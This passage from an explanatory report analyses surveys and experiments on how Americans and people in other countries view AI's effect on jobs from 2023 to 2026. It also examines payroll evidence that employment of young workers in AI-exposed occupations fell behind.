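Other surveys found similar results. Choi, Lee and colleagues surveyed 1,206 American adults and found that people who got more information about AI from the media supported it more strongly. Information from friends and family made no clear difference. The National Communication Association's *Exploring How Americans Think about AI* analysed Pew's December 2022 survey and found a weak correlation of 0.15 between how much people had heard about AI and how excited they were, which means the two measures share only about 2% of their variation. The same person can also feel both trust and fear. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on attitudes to AI, describes a 2024 American survey in which using AI news was associated with both.

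These correlations don't show that news made people like AI, because enthusiasts read more about technology anyway. Brewer and colleagues come closest to showing this, since they measured news habits before the change in attitudes, but enthusiasts may have been growing more supportive of AI for other reasons. Support for AI, like answers to Pew's mood question, is also a poor measure of worry about jobs.

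In the surveys, people who followed the news were more favourable to AI, yet the country as a whole became more concerned about it. One possible explanation is that people who follow technology news regularly see hopeful stories about new products, while everyone else hears about AI mainly when something alarming happens. Pew's figures for 2023 fit this explanation only loosely, because concern rose almost as much among people who had heard a lot about AI as among those who had heard a little.

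### Experiments on AI and jobs

The largest experiment on this subject, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. It randomly assigned them to read either a three-paragraph statement by an invented politician or nothing. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised to promote AI. A balanced version combined the two.

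Among people who read nothing, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. Participants also wrote two arguments for or against intervention, and the researchers used a language model to count how many mentioned job losses. The table gives the percentage-point difference from the group that read nothing.

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
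| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The 12-point rise looks like agenda-setting, because reading about job losses made people more likely to bring them up. Some may have been repeating what they had read a minute earlier, and people can mention a problem without worrying about it. The effect on demand for intervention is also hard to interpret, because the pessimistic statement contained both a forecast and a promise to protect workers, and either could have persuaded people.

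All three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for redistribution, and probably for regulation and education as well, so merely raising the subject seems to have had some effect. Pessimistic statements may also have less effect as more people become pessimistic. People who started out optimistic about the technology responded more to the pessimistic statement, and pessimists responded more to the optimistic one. Among people who read no statement, 66% already expected AI to reduce jobs, so there were fewer people left to persuade with another warning.

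Battiston and colleagues also offered every participant a choice of petitions about AI, each with a link to the real one on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement lowered the share willing to sign by about 3 percentage points.

Amodei's warning included a deadline. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether such deadlines affect opinion. They told people that advanced AI would cause job losses by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060, and told a control group nothing. *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), published by Menon's university, UC Merced, reports that among the 2,440 American adults in the sample, the earlier dates made people slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

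If this result carries over to television, Amodei's timeline of "one to five years" made his warning only slightly more worrying. But the participants read about a forecast in a survey and may not have believed that AI could do so much by 2026. A warning from the head of an AI company, who might be expected to reassure people, could be more convincing.

Information about a person's own occupation may affect policy views more. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2022) gave a representative sample of American workers estimates of how likely automation was to eliminate jobs in particular occupations. The estimates changed how much tax and government support the workers wanted, but not their plans to protect themselves. Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their occupation.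 The videos affected support for regulating AI and taxing automation, but not for redistribution in general.

The experiments disagree about policy views, perhaps because they told people different things. The guests on 60 Minutes and The Daily Show rarely said anything specific about a viewer's own occupation. They mostly gave general forecasts like the ones Menon and Zhang tested, which had small effects.

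Little is known about how long these effects last. Brewer and McKnight measured beliefs straight after the clip, and Battiston and colleagues asked most of their questions in the same survey as the statement. According to ScienceBlog, Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their single survey cannot show how views change over months or years. Alarm caused by an interview may fade within days, or further coverage may renew it.

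### How far one programme could move a national poll

A programme's direct effect on a national poll depends on how many people watch and how much they change:

change in the poll = share of adults who watched × change among those who watched

Suppose that a programme raises the share of its viewers who are mainly concerned about AI by 10 percentage points. That is a generous assumption for a single broadcast but not an unreasonable one, because the effects of the climate clips on viewers' own beliefs (d = 0.24 to 0.30) would equal about 9 to 12 points on a question that divides people evenly.

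There are about 260 million adults in the United States. The 60 Minutes season opener in September 2025 had 10.03 million viewers, or 3.9% of that number if all of them were adults. If Amodei's interview that November drew as many, the calculation is:

0.039 × 10 ≈ 0.4 points

Stewart's AI episode had 1.67 million viewers within three days, which implies a shift in public opinion of less than 0.1 points. That would be too small to detect by comparing two recent Pew surveys, because the margin of error on the change between them was about 2.4 points.

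Counting online clips raises the limit. Brewer and McKnight report that Last Week Tonight averaged 4.1 million viewers a week in its first season, and that its climate segment had 6.3 million views on YouTube two years after the broadcast. The 15 million weekly online views for 60 Minutes cover all its stories. The table is based on the extreme assumption that every view came from a different American adult who had missed the broadcast and was watching the story in question.

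| What people saw | People reached | Share of adults | Largest change in the poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Daily Show, within three days | 1.67 million | 0.6% | 0.1 points |
| 60 Minutes, broadcast only | 10 million | 3.9% | 0.4 points |
| Last Week Tonight, with YouTube | 10.4 million | 4.0% | 0.4 points |
| 60 Minutes, with online views | 25 million | 9.6% | 1.0 point |
| Ten reports, each reaching 25 million | about 165 million | 64% | 6.4 points |

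The last row assumes that each report reaches a random 9.6% of adults, so that the share who see at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.096)¹⁰ ≈ 0.64

A rise of 6.4 points would be easy to detect. But real audiences overlap much more than random ones, because people who watch 60 Minutes one Sunday tend to watch it the next. If the same 10 million people saw all ten reports and nobody else did, the change would again be 0.4 points, unless repetition added to the effect. But about half of Americans were already mainly concerned about AI by 2025. If the same was true of those viewers, and all the others became concerned too, the national figure would rise by only about 2 points.

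These limits leave out people who heard about an interview second-hand. Those people may well have outnumbered the original audience for a forecast as widely quoted as Amodei's.

If coverage alone caused the 14-point jump in concern in 2023 and reached every adult, it must have moved them by 14 points on average. If it reached only half of them, it must have moved that half by 28. One clip or statement had a smaller effect in most of these experiments, so no single interview could have produced the rise. Americans had eight months of coverage between the two surveys, however, and that much coverage could have produced it.

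### Reverse causation and other explanations

Worry can also lead to coverage. An editor who knows that half the country is mainly concerned about AI has a good reason to invite somebody to talk about it. Hinton's 60 Minutes interview and the longer ones about jobs all came after the 2023 jump in concern, which fits this explanation. Researchers who compared the number of interviews with poll results year by year might find that both had risen and wrongly conclude that the interviews caused the worry.

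But public worry does not always attract attention. Battiston and colleagues found that political parties in Europe and the United States said little about AI and automation in their programmes and on social media, even though most survey respondents expected job losses. Journalists and politicians have different incentives, so this is only weak evidence about how editors choose guests.

A third event could also drive both news coverage and public concern. When OpenAI released GPT-4, journalists wrote about it and people tried it, and either could have raised concern without the other. Changes in survey questions can also mislead. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of surveys in Latin America, found that concern about losing jobs to AI peaked in 2018, years before ChatGPT, and suggests that this was likely due to changes in the question and heavier media attention. If the new wording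 made people sound more worried, media coverage may have contributed little to the peak.

Workers may also learn to fear AI by using it, as Gallup has suggested. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers to estimate their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. The average estimate was 25% among those who used it at work and 18% among those who did not. Among users in similar occupations, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate about 3 percentage points higher. Hartley and colleagues take this as support for the idea that workers learn this fear through use.

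Using AI at work can explain only a small part of the overall level of fear. The average estimate among all workers was 20%, 2 points higher than among those who did not use AI at work. Some of these non-users may have tried it at home, but many must have based their estimates on what they read, watched or heard from others, or on a general sense that their jobs were insecure.

Polling the same people just before and after a scheduled interview would help separate these explanations, especially if pollsters also questioned similar people who did not watch it. A third poll a month later would show whether any effect had lasted.

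## Public opinion in 2025 and 2026

Americans' general mood toward AI was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, but more of them expected it to reduce the number of jobs, and more workers feared losing their own. Most of this change seems to have come after the spring of 2025.

### What American polls found

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 71% expected it to lead to fewer US jobs. Only 5% expected more jobs, while 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure, according to McClain and Park. In August, 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology would make their job obsolete, the highest share since Gallup first asked the question in 2017. Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026) reports that worry grew among workers with and without degrees, whereas almost all of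 the rise between 2021 and 2023 had been among graduates.

Three other series help show whether these changes were limited to Pew's and Gallup's questions. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports an annual survey with Bentley University on whether AI does more harm than good and how it will affect the number of US jobs over 10 years. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, conducted from March 19 to 23, 2026, that repeated several questions from April 2025. The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026) compares a Reuters/Ipsos poll from June 2026 with one from 2023.

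| Question | 2023 or 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Bentley–Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: concerned about increasing use of AI | 68% | not available | 73% |
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | not available | 44% | 55% |
| Pew: fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% | not asked | 71% |
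| Bentley–Gallup: fewer US jobs over 10 years | 75% | 73% | 79% |
| Quinnipiac: fewer job opportunities for people | not available | 56% | 70% |
| Gallup: workers worried technology will make their job obsolete | 22% | 20% | 27% |
| Quinnipiac: workers concerned AI may make their job obsolete | not available | 21% | 30% |

Pew's mood question and the Bentley–Gallup question about harm both ended within a point of their 2023 levels, so the mood was roughly flat over the whole period. It seems to have worsened in the last year, though Pew's series doesn't show this. The Bentley–Gallup measure had improved considerably by 2025 but then lost almost all of that gain, and Quinnipiac's measure of harm rose by 11 points in 11 months.

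The figures for all five job questions rose. Two of the questions have figures for 2023, 2025 and 2026, and both fell by 2 points from 2023 to 2025 before rising in 2026. Quinnipiac's increases are too large to be chance. Its margin of error was 3.3 points for all adults and 4.3 for the 800 who were employed. If the margins in 2025 were similar, a change of about 5 points among all adults or 6 among workers could be noise, but the rises were 14 and 9.

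Polls differ on when the public became more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. If YouGov and Quinnipiac were measuring the same opinion, most of the 14-point rise in Quinnipiac's polls must have occurred between April and September 2025.

The two best-known Reuters/Ipsos results come from different questions, one about the whole country and the other about the respondent's household. In August 2025, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In June 2026, 53% feared that it could cost them or someone in their household a job, while 37% were not concerned and 10% were unsure or did not answer. The 18-point difference is therefore not evidence that fear fell over those ten months.

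*Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports an October 2026 index based on an online survey of more than 7,300 adults, which CivicScience conducted for Axios. Overall sentiment about AI was slightly negative, at 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Positive answers led by 10 points on whether AI would speed up economic growth, but negative answers led by 30.4 points on whether it would create more jobs. These answers may simply mean that many people expect a bigger economy that needs fewer workers, which is close to what the signers of the Triple Revolution memorandum expected in 1964. Berkowitz instead sees a gap between what people expect for the country and what they expect for themselves, but the statement about jobs doesn't mention the respondent's own job.

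### Why job worries grew and the general mood did not

Pew's total stayed flat partly because its question about feelings toward AI has only three possible answers. Somebody who was uneasy about AI in 2023 and frightened by 2026 would have chosen "more concerned than excited" both times. A question with degrees of worry can detect that kind of change, and the headline of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) suggests that worry did grow. In the poll behind it, taken from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Pew's flat total also combines a rise in concern among adults under 30 with a fall among those aged 50 to 64.

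Expectations of job losses can also rise without people feeling worse about AI overall. In 2024, 64% of adults expected fewer jobs but only 51% were mainly concerned about AI, so at least 13% expected fewer jobs without being mainly concerned. By 2026 that minimum had risen to 19%.

People may hold both views because they are using AI more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19, 2026. Its topline report groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month.

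| Use of AI in the past month | Expected a negative effect on the US over 10 years | Expected a negative effect on jobs over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 58% |
| Up to a few times | 40% | 59% |
| Many times or almost daily | 29% | 57% |

Frequent users were much less gloomy than other people about what AI would do to the country, but about equally gloomy about jobs. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose substantially between the summer of 2024 and February 2026. If using AI makes people like it more but doesn't reassure them about work, wider use would hold down general concern while pessimism about jobs could still rise. The table can't show that this happened, because people who already liked AI were probably more willing to use it. Views were similarly mixed in a CBS News (2026) poll from May 13 to 15, in which 68% thought AI companies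 were trying to make tasks easier for people and 78% thought they were trying to replace human workers.

This would explain why the mood stayed flat, but not why the job forecast rose. People may have noticed that AI was getting better. According to Gallup, the share who thought AI did worse than a person fell between 2023 and 2026 by 7 points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most people still thought AI was no better than a human at these tasks, but an employer may not need it to be better if it is cheaper. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8% said slower.

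News coverage is another possible explanation, and the timing fits some of the figures. Amodei gave his warning about entry-level jobs on May 28, 2025, between Quinnipiac's two polls. Gallup's measure of personal fear fits less well, because it was 20% in August 2025, nearly three months after the warning and 2 points lower than in 2023, and rose only in the following year. Television forecasts may have changed what people expected for the country without making many of them afraid for themselves.

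Personal fear seems to depend more on what happens at work. Sanders (2026) reports that a February 2026 Gallup survey found that more employees were using AI frequently and more were alarmed that new technology would replace their jobs. Workers in occupations with high exposure scores were more afraid of displacement than others, and Gallup found that this gap began to widen in the first quarter of 2026. Television alone would not obviously explain why the gap grew.

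A weak job market could have produced some of the same answers, because losing a job is more frightening when it would be hard to find another. Employers were laying off few people but also hiring few. Fortune (2025) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 47% of adults had little or no confidence that they could find a good job, up from 37% in October 2023. In Pew's survey of 5,062 adults from September 28 to October 4, 2026, 48% were very concerned about people who want work being unable to find it. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggest that fear of AI may already be reducing people's confidence in the labour market.

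The history of Pew's question gives little support to that suggestion. The figure was between 27% and 31% from 2022 to January 2024, then rose to 40% by September 2024, well before the prominent warnings about AI and office jobs. The two parties moved in opposite directions after Donald Trump took office. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026) shows that between September 2024 and July 2026, the share who were very concerned fell from 42% to 29% among Republicans and rose from 38% to 57% among Democrats. People in both parties faced the same labour market and the same AI, so much of this movement must reflect what they thought of the president. The parties differed much less in their concern about the role of AI in the economy, at 45% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats.

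General job insecurity doesn't explain the fear of AI very well either. SSRS's *Economic Attitudes Tracker Wave 5* (2026), which surveyed about 1,030 people each time, found that 36% were very or moderately worried about their job stability in March 2025 and 38% in February 2026. Over almost the same months, Quinnipiac found that fear of AI making one's own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Perhaps some workers who already felt insecure began to blame AI. The new fear may also have been fairly mild, since only 10% of workers were very concerned, up from 6%.

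People may also have been responding to job losses that had already begun. By 2026 some economists had found falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI. These losses could explain part of the rise since 2025, but not why a large majority already expected fewer jobs in 2023.

### Why countries with the same technology differ

In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. In the median country, 34% of adults were more concerned, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited. The share who were more concerned ranged from 16% in South Korea to 50% in the United States and Italy. People in all three countries can use much the same chatbots, and South Korean factories have more robots per worker than those of any other country, so having more of the technology doesn't necessarily make people more worried about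 it.

Ipsos found a similar spread in its 30-country survey from the spring of 2025, in which 53% said that products using AI made them nervous and 52% said that the products excited them. Nervousness was again strongest in English-speaking countries, while people in much of Asia were more excited than nervous. A year earlier, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia had said such products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States and 36% in the Netherlands. Ipsos interviews people online, so its respondents in countries such as Indonesia and India are more urban, better educated and better off than the population as a whole, which may explain some of the enthusiasm.

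Neither question is about jobs, and workers in a country that is enthusiastic about AI do not necessarily feel that their jobs are safe. In 2023, Ipsos asked workers whether AI was likely to replace their current job within five years. The share who said yes was lowest in northern Europe and highest in Southeast Asia, which was also among the most enthusiastic regions. A worker in Jakarta who expects to change jobs anyway might welcome AI even if it replaces her current job, particularly if she thinks the next one will pay more.

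Europeans show the same mixture. In a Eurobarometer survey from spring 2024, a little over 60% viewed robots and AI at work positively, and more than 70% thought they improved productivity. In 2017, a similar share (61%) viewed robots and AI positively, while 72% agreed that they steal people's jobs. The questions aren't identical, but the results show no sign of the jump in concern that Pew recorded in the United States in 2023.

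Trust in government may explain part of the difference between countries, since people who expect the state to protect them have less reason to fear AI. In Pew's 2025 survey, 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks, and nearly half of Greeks were mainly concerned about AI. Americans still had doubts in May 2026, when two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. But trust could also result from optimism, as people who see little danger in AI may think it easy to regulate.

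Other explanations are plausible but harder to test. People whose incomes grew quickly during earlier technological change may expect to benefit from the next one. In ageing countries that are short of workers, such as South Korea and Japan, people may see a machine that does somebody's job more as help than as competition. Americans often depend on an employer for health insurance, which makes losing a job more dangerous. That can't be the full explanation, though, because Italians have public healthcare and were just as concerned.

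Some of the gap may come from translating "concerned" and "excited", or from people in some cultures avoiding the ends of a scale. Many Indian respondents were also judging something they barely knew, since only about one in seven Indians had heard a lot about AI in 2025, compared with about half of Americans. No survey yet separates these explanations. Doing so would require asking the same people in many countries about trust, job security and AI, preferably more than once.

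### Whether opinions about AI are shallow

Sceptics can object that most people have never thought much about AI and employment, and just say something when a pollster calls. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse made this argument about political surveys, after finding that many people changed their answers when interviewers returned with the same question. If this is true of AI, the 71% figure for people who forecast fewer jobs may reflect little more than reactions to the question.

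Annenberg's researchers could check this because 1,241 people took part in both their early 2026 and summer 2026 surveys. Among the 1,089 included in the comparison, the correlation between the two answers about AI's expected effect on the United States was 0.64, whereas random answers would have given about 0. The correlation for answers about how often they used AI was 0.66. People's views of AI were therefore about as stable over four months as their reports of how often they used it. Annenberg did not repeat its question about jobs, so the stability of that forecast is unknown.

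Stable views can change when an issue affects people's own area. Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% between the same two surveys. The rise was about the same size among people who took part in both, so a change in who answered didn't cause it.

Only 7% of respondents told Annenberg they were not sure how AI would affect employment, compared with 17% for the economy, 26% for household utility costs and 30% for competition with China. If people were guessing about jobs, many should have chosen "not sure". In a YouGov survey of 1,128 adults in August 2025, 19% did not know the answer to a broader question, whether AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, so more Americans apparently have a view about AI and jobs than about AI in general.

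Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. A firmly held forecast for 2046 may therefore rest on very little knowledge, and so may some of the forecasts experts make on television.

### How much the wording matters

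Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports results for a question that let people say they were not sure. In May, YouGov (2026) reported results for a question without that option. Fox News polled registered voters in January, and the AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives AP-NORC's exact figure for "about right".

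| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | about 60% | about 30% | 6% | not reported |
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May | 71% | 27% | 2% | none |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

YouGov's figure is 8 points higher than Pew's, which looks like growing alarm between February and May. Leave out the people who told Pew they were not sure, however, and the difference disappears:

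63 / (63 + 19 + 2) = 75%

Among people with an opinion, Pew's share was slightly higher than YouGov's. Three weeks after its May poll, YouGov asked a similar question, and the share answering "too quickly" was lower in every political group. Among independents, it fell from 69% to 59%. YouGov (2026) noted the earlier question beside the new one, and the difference between the results is not good evidence of a sudden loss of worry.

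Forecasts about jobs are just as sensitive to question wording. In 2026 a majority of Americans in each of five surveys expected AI to be bad for employment, but the share was 58% in Annenberg's survey, 63% in YouGov's, 70% in Quinnipiac's, 71% in Pew's and 79% in the Bentley–Gallup survey. Annenberg asked about a negative "impact" and let people answer that good and bad effects would be equal, which 23% did. The others asked about the number of jobs or opportunities, and either specified different periods or gave none. A journalist could make the public sound moderately or overwhelmingly pessimistic by choosing among these figures.

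Results vary even more for questions about people's own jobs. In early 2026, Annenberg found that 29% of all adults were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI, while 41% were not worried and 30% were not working. Among those working, about 41% were worried (29 of every 70). Gallup's figure for workers was 27% and Quinnipiac's was 30%. Annenberg's question covered reduced hours as well as lost jobs, and workers can expect shorter hours without expecting their occupation to disappear.

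The list of possible answers also affects poll results. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a poll in which 29% chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. More than half therefore chose one of the two electricity problems the poll offered. When Pew asked people in 2025 for their main reason for rating AI's risks as high, electricity was not among the leading answers.

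### How much the issue matters to people

A firm opinion may still have little influence on what someone does or how they vote. In July 2026 Pew asked 3,554 adults how concerned they were about economic issues. The cost of healthcare came first, with 69% very concerned, followed by food and consumer goods (66%), housing (64%), petrol (56%) and electricity (54%). The role of AI in the economy came next at 49%, ahead of people being unable to find work (44%) and the stock market (18%). By early October half of adults were very concerned about AI's role, but prices still worried more people, as the title of *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) indicates.

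In Pew's poll, 49% said they were very concerned about "the role of AI in the economy", a high share for an issue that most voters had barely heard of five years before. But respondents could say they were very concerned about every issue, and the phrase could mean electricity bills or a stock-market bubble as well as jobs. Similarly, about 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to protect American workers in its approach to AI, but they could rate every other goal on the list just as highly.

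Support can shrink when people have to give up even something small. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, far fewer people signed a petition about AI than said they would. Voters also had no obvious party to turn to. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. That makes it harder for worry to change a vote, but also less likely that people were just repeating their party's line.

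### Polls by campaigners and think tanks

Organisations that want a particular policy also publish polls, and they can choose the questions and the results they highlight. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, reported that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety was proven. The phrase "until safety is proven" makes a pause sound prudent, and support might have been lower if the question had also mentioned lost medical advances or competition from China.

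Independent polls broadly agree with the institute's findings. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% in Annenberg's summer survey. But thinking that AI is moving too fast is a much weaker position than wanting to stop it, so these results support the institute's finding on regulation better than its finding on a pause.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, published a more hopeful account based on its author's own polling of voters. In that polling, 42% thought AI would be more helpful in future and 39% more harmful, and the share who felt worried had fallen over three years to around four in ten. Most independent results from 2026 are much less favourable. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% expected mainly negative effects on society and 16% mainly positive ones, and Quinnipiac found that 55%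 expected more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good. Even in the think tank's polling, voters asked to choose were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about people losing control of it.

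## Jobs for young workers in exposed occupations, 2025 and 2026

As worry about AI and jobs grew in 2025 and 2026, economists found that employment had fallen behind for one group of Americans, workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The best-known evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which three Stanford University economists first released in August 2025. In the latest version, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2026) estimate that by June 2026 employment in this group was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused, and unemployment among recent graduates shows little sign of it.

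### Payroll records and exposure groups

The payroll company ADP handles wages for more than 26 million workers at American firms. The Stanford economists used its anonymised records for firms that appeared in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had between 3.5 million and 5 million employees at a time. The economists kept only full-time workers under 70. The sample was large enough to follow groups as narrow as customer service staff in their early twenties month by month, which ordinary surveys are too small to do.

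They then ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups. Software developers and customer service representatives score high, and nursing aides score low. *AI and Labor Market Trends* (Chandar, 2026) lists mathematicians, court reporters and proofreaders among the most exposed.

The economists found no widespread displacement across all ages. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 2%, while employment in every older group grew, by as much as 11% for people aged 35 to 40.

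### What the 19% means

The 19% compares young workers in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with young workers in the other three. If both groups start at 100 in November 2022, by June 2026 the exposed group is at about 89 and the less exposed group at about 110:

1 − 89/110 ≈ 0.19

The 19% is therefore the gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed group. The 11% fall in the exposed group doesn't measure job losses either. Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so the group was by then made up mostly of different people. It shrank because fewer people joined it than aged out.

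The exposed occupations accounted for about 57% of young workers' jobs in 2022, so their 11% decline reduced total employment in the age group by about 6% (0.57 × 11). Growth of 10% in other occupations offset about 4 points of that (0.43 × 10), leaving the overall fall of 2%.

Some of the people missing from exposed jobs may have moved to less exposed ones, in which case the 19% estimate includes them twice. If AI only moved young people between the two groups, without changing how many had jobs, both groups would have shrunk by 2% without AI. AI would then have reduced employment in exposed jobs by about 9% (1 − 89/98), not 19%. Nobody knows how many young people switched this way, but the calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the comparison group.

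In the same exposed occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%, so whatever held back young workers did not have the same effect on their more experienced colleagues.

### Why 13%, 16% and 19% are not one series

News reports have quoted three figures from the study. The first two come from a different calculation than the third, so the steady increase across the three is not reliable evidence of a trend.

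In the 2025 versions, the economists emphasised an estimate that controls for shocks to each firm. Suppose a bank employs 100 young people in exposed jobs and 100 in less exposed jobs, and in a bad year these numbers fall to 80 and 90. They attribute the shared part of the fall to the bank's own troubles and count only the difference between the two groups. Since 80/90 is 0.89, exposed employment has fallen by 11% relative to the rest. High interest rates or a lost customer cannot produce this result if they affect all of the bank's young staff equally.

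| Version | Data up to | Controlling for shocks to each firm | Simple gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 7% in the most exposed fifth, 11% in the next | 19% |

The economists later worked out the 15% figure by applying the simple method to the older data. By that measure, the gap widened by 4 points in 11 months.

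The estimates with firm controls have become less certain. The economists improved how they match job titles to occupations, filled in missing titles (roughly 30% of the sample lacks one), and loosened their rules about which firms to include. Under the original rules, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrinks from 11% to 5% with the new data, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if AI had no effect. In the second most exposed fifth, the decline goes from 10% to 12% and remains statistically significant. This pattern fits poorly with AI as the cause, since the most exposed occupations should suffer at least as much as the next group, although exposure scores are rough enough to put some occupations in the wrong fifth.

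The published 13% and 16% also look slightly too high for what they describe. In the November version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) report a decline of 15 log points, or 0.15 in natural logarithms, which is a fall of 14% because e^(−0.15) is 0.86. The 16% appears to be the same gap as a percentage of the lower group's level, since e^(0.15) is 1.16. The difference is small, but it is another reason not to compare the 16% with the later 19%.

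### Fewer hires rather than more dismissals

An employer can end up with fewer workers in a group by dismissing people or by hiring fewer. To find out which it was, the economists counted those who joined and those who left each firm's payroll over 12 months, and divided each count by the number employed at the start.

Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for workers of every age, in what economists call a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas mass dismissals would have had the opposite effect. The gap in young workers' employment between these occupations comes from hiring. If 40 of a department's 100 young workers leave or turn 26 in a year and the manager hires only 35 young replacements, the group shrinks by 5% even if nobody is dismissed.

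The harm therefore falls mainly on applicants, who are hard to find in surveys. Dixon asked people with jobs whether they had lost a previous one to AI. A graduate who couldn't find a first job would have had no loss to report, and probably wouldn't know that AI was involved. Applicants may not bear most of the harm everywhere, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

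The Stanford economists' best evidence that AI is involved comes from how people use it. Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude models by whether the user hands over a task (automation) or works on it with the AI (collaboration), and the economists compared occupations by both kinds of use. Employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automation was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. It was about 4 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and the difference was close to zero for people over 40. Collaboration had no clear link with young workers' employment and a slightly positive link with employment among workers over 40.

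One possible reason for the age difference is that AI is good at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate brings to a job. It is worse at what people learn from years of practice, such as knowing which client will object to a contract. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on formal knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation.

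Base salaries for young new hires, by contrast, showed no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. If demand for young workers in exposed jobs had fallen, economists would expect their pay to weaken eventually too. But salaries often adjust slowly, and these figures exclude bonuses and shares.

### Education, the pandemic and the payroll sample

With no controls, young workers' employment growth since November 2022 was 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference fell to 9 points and was only weakly significant. In a second sample of firms, the same comparison reduced the difference from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

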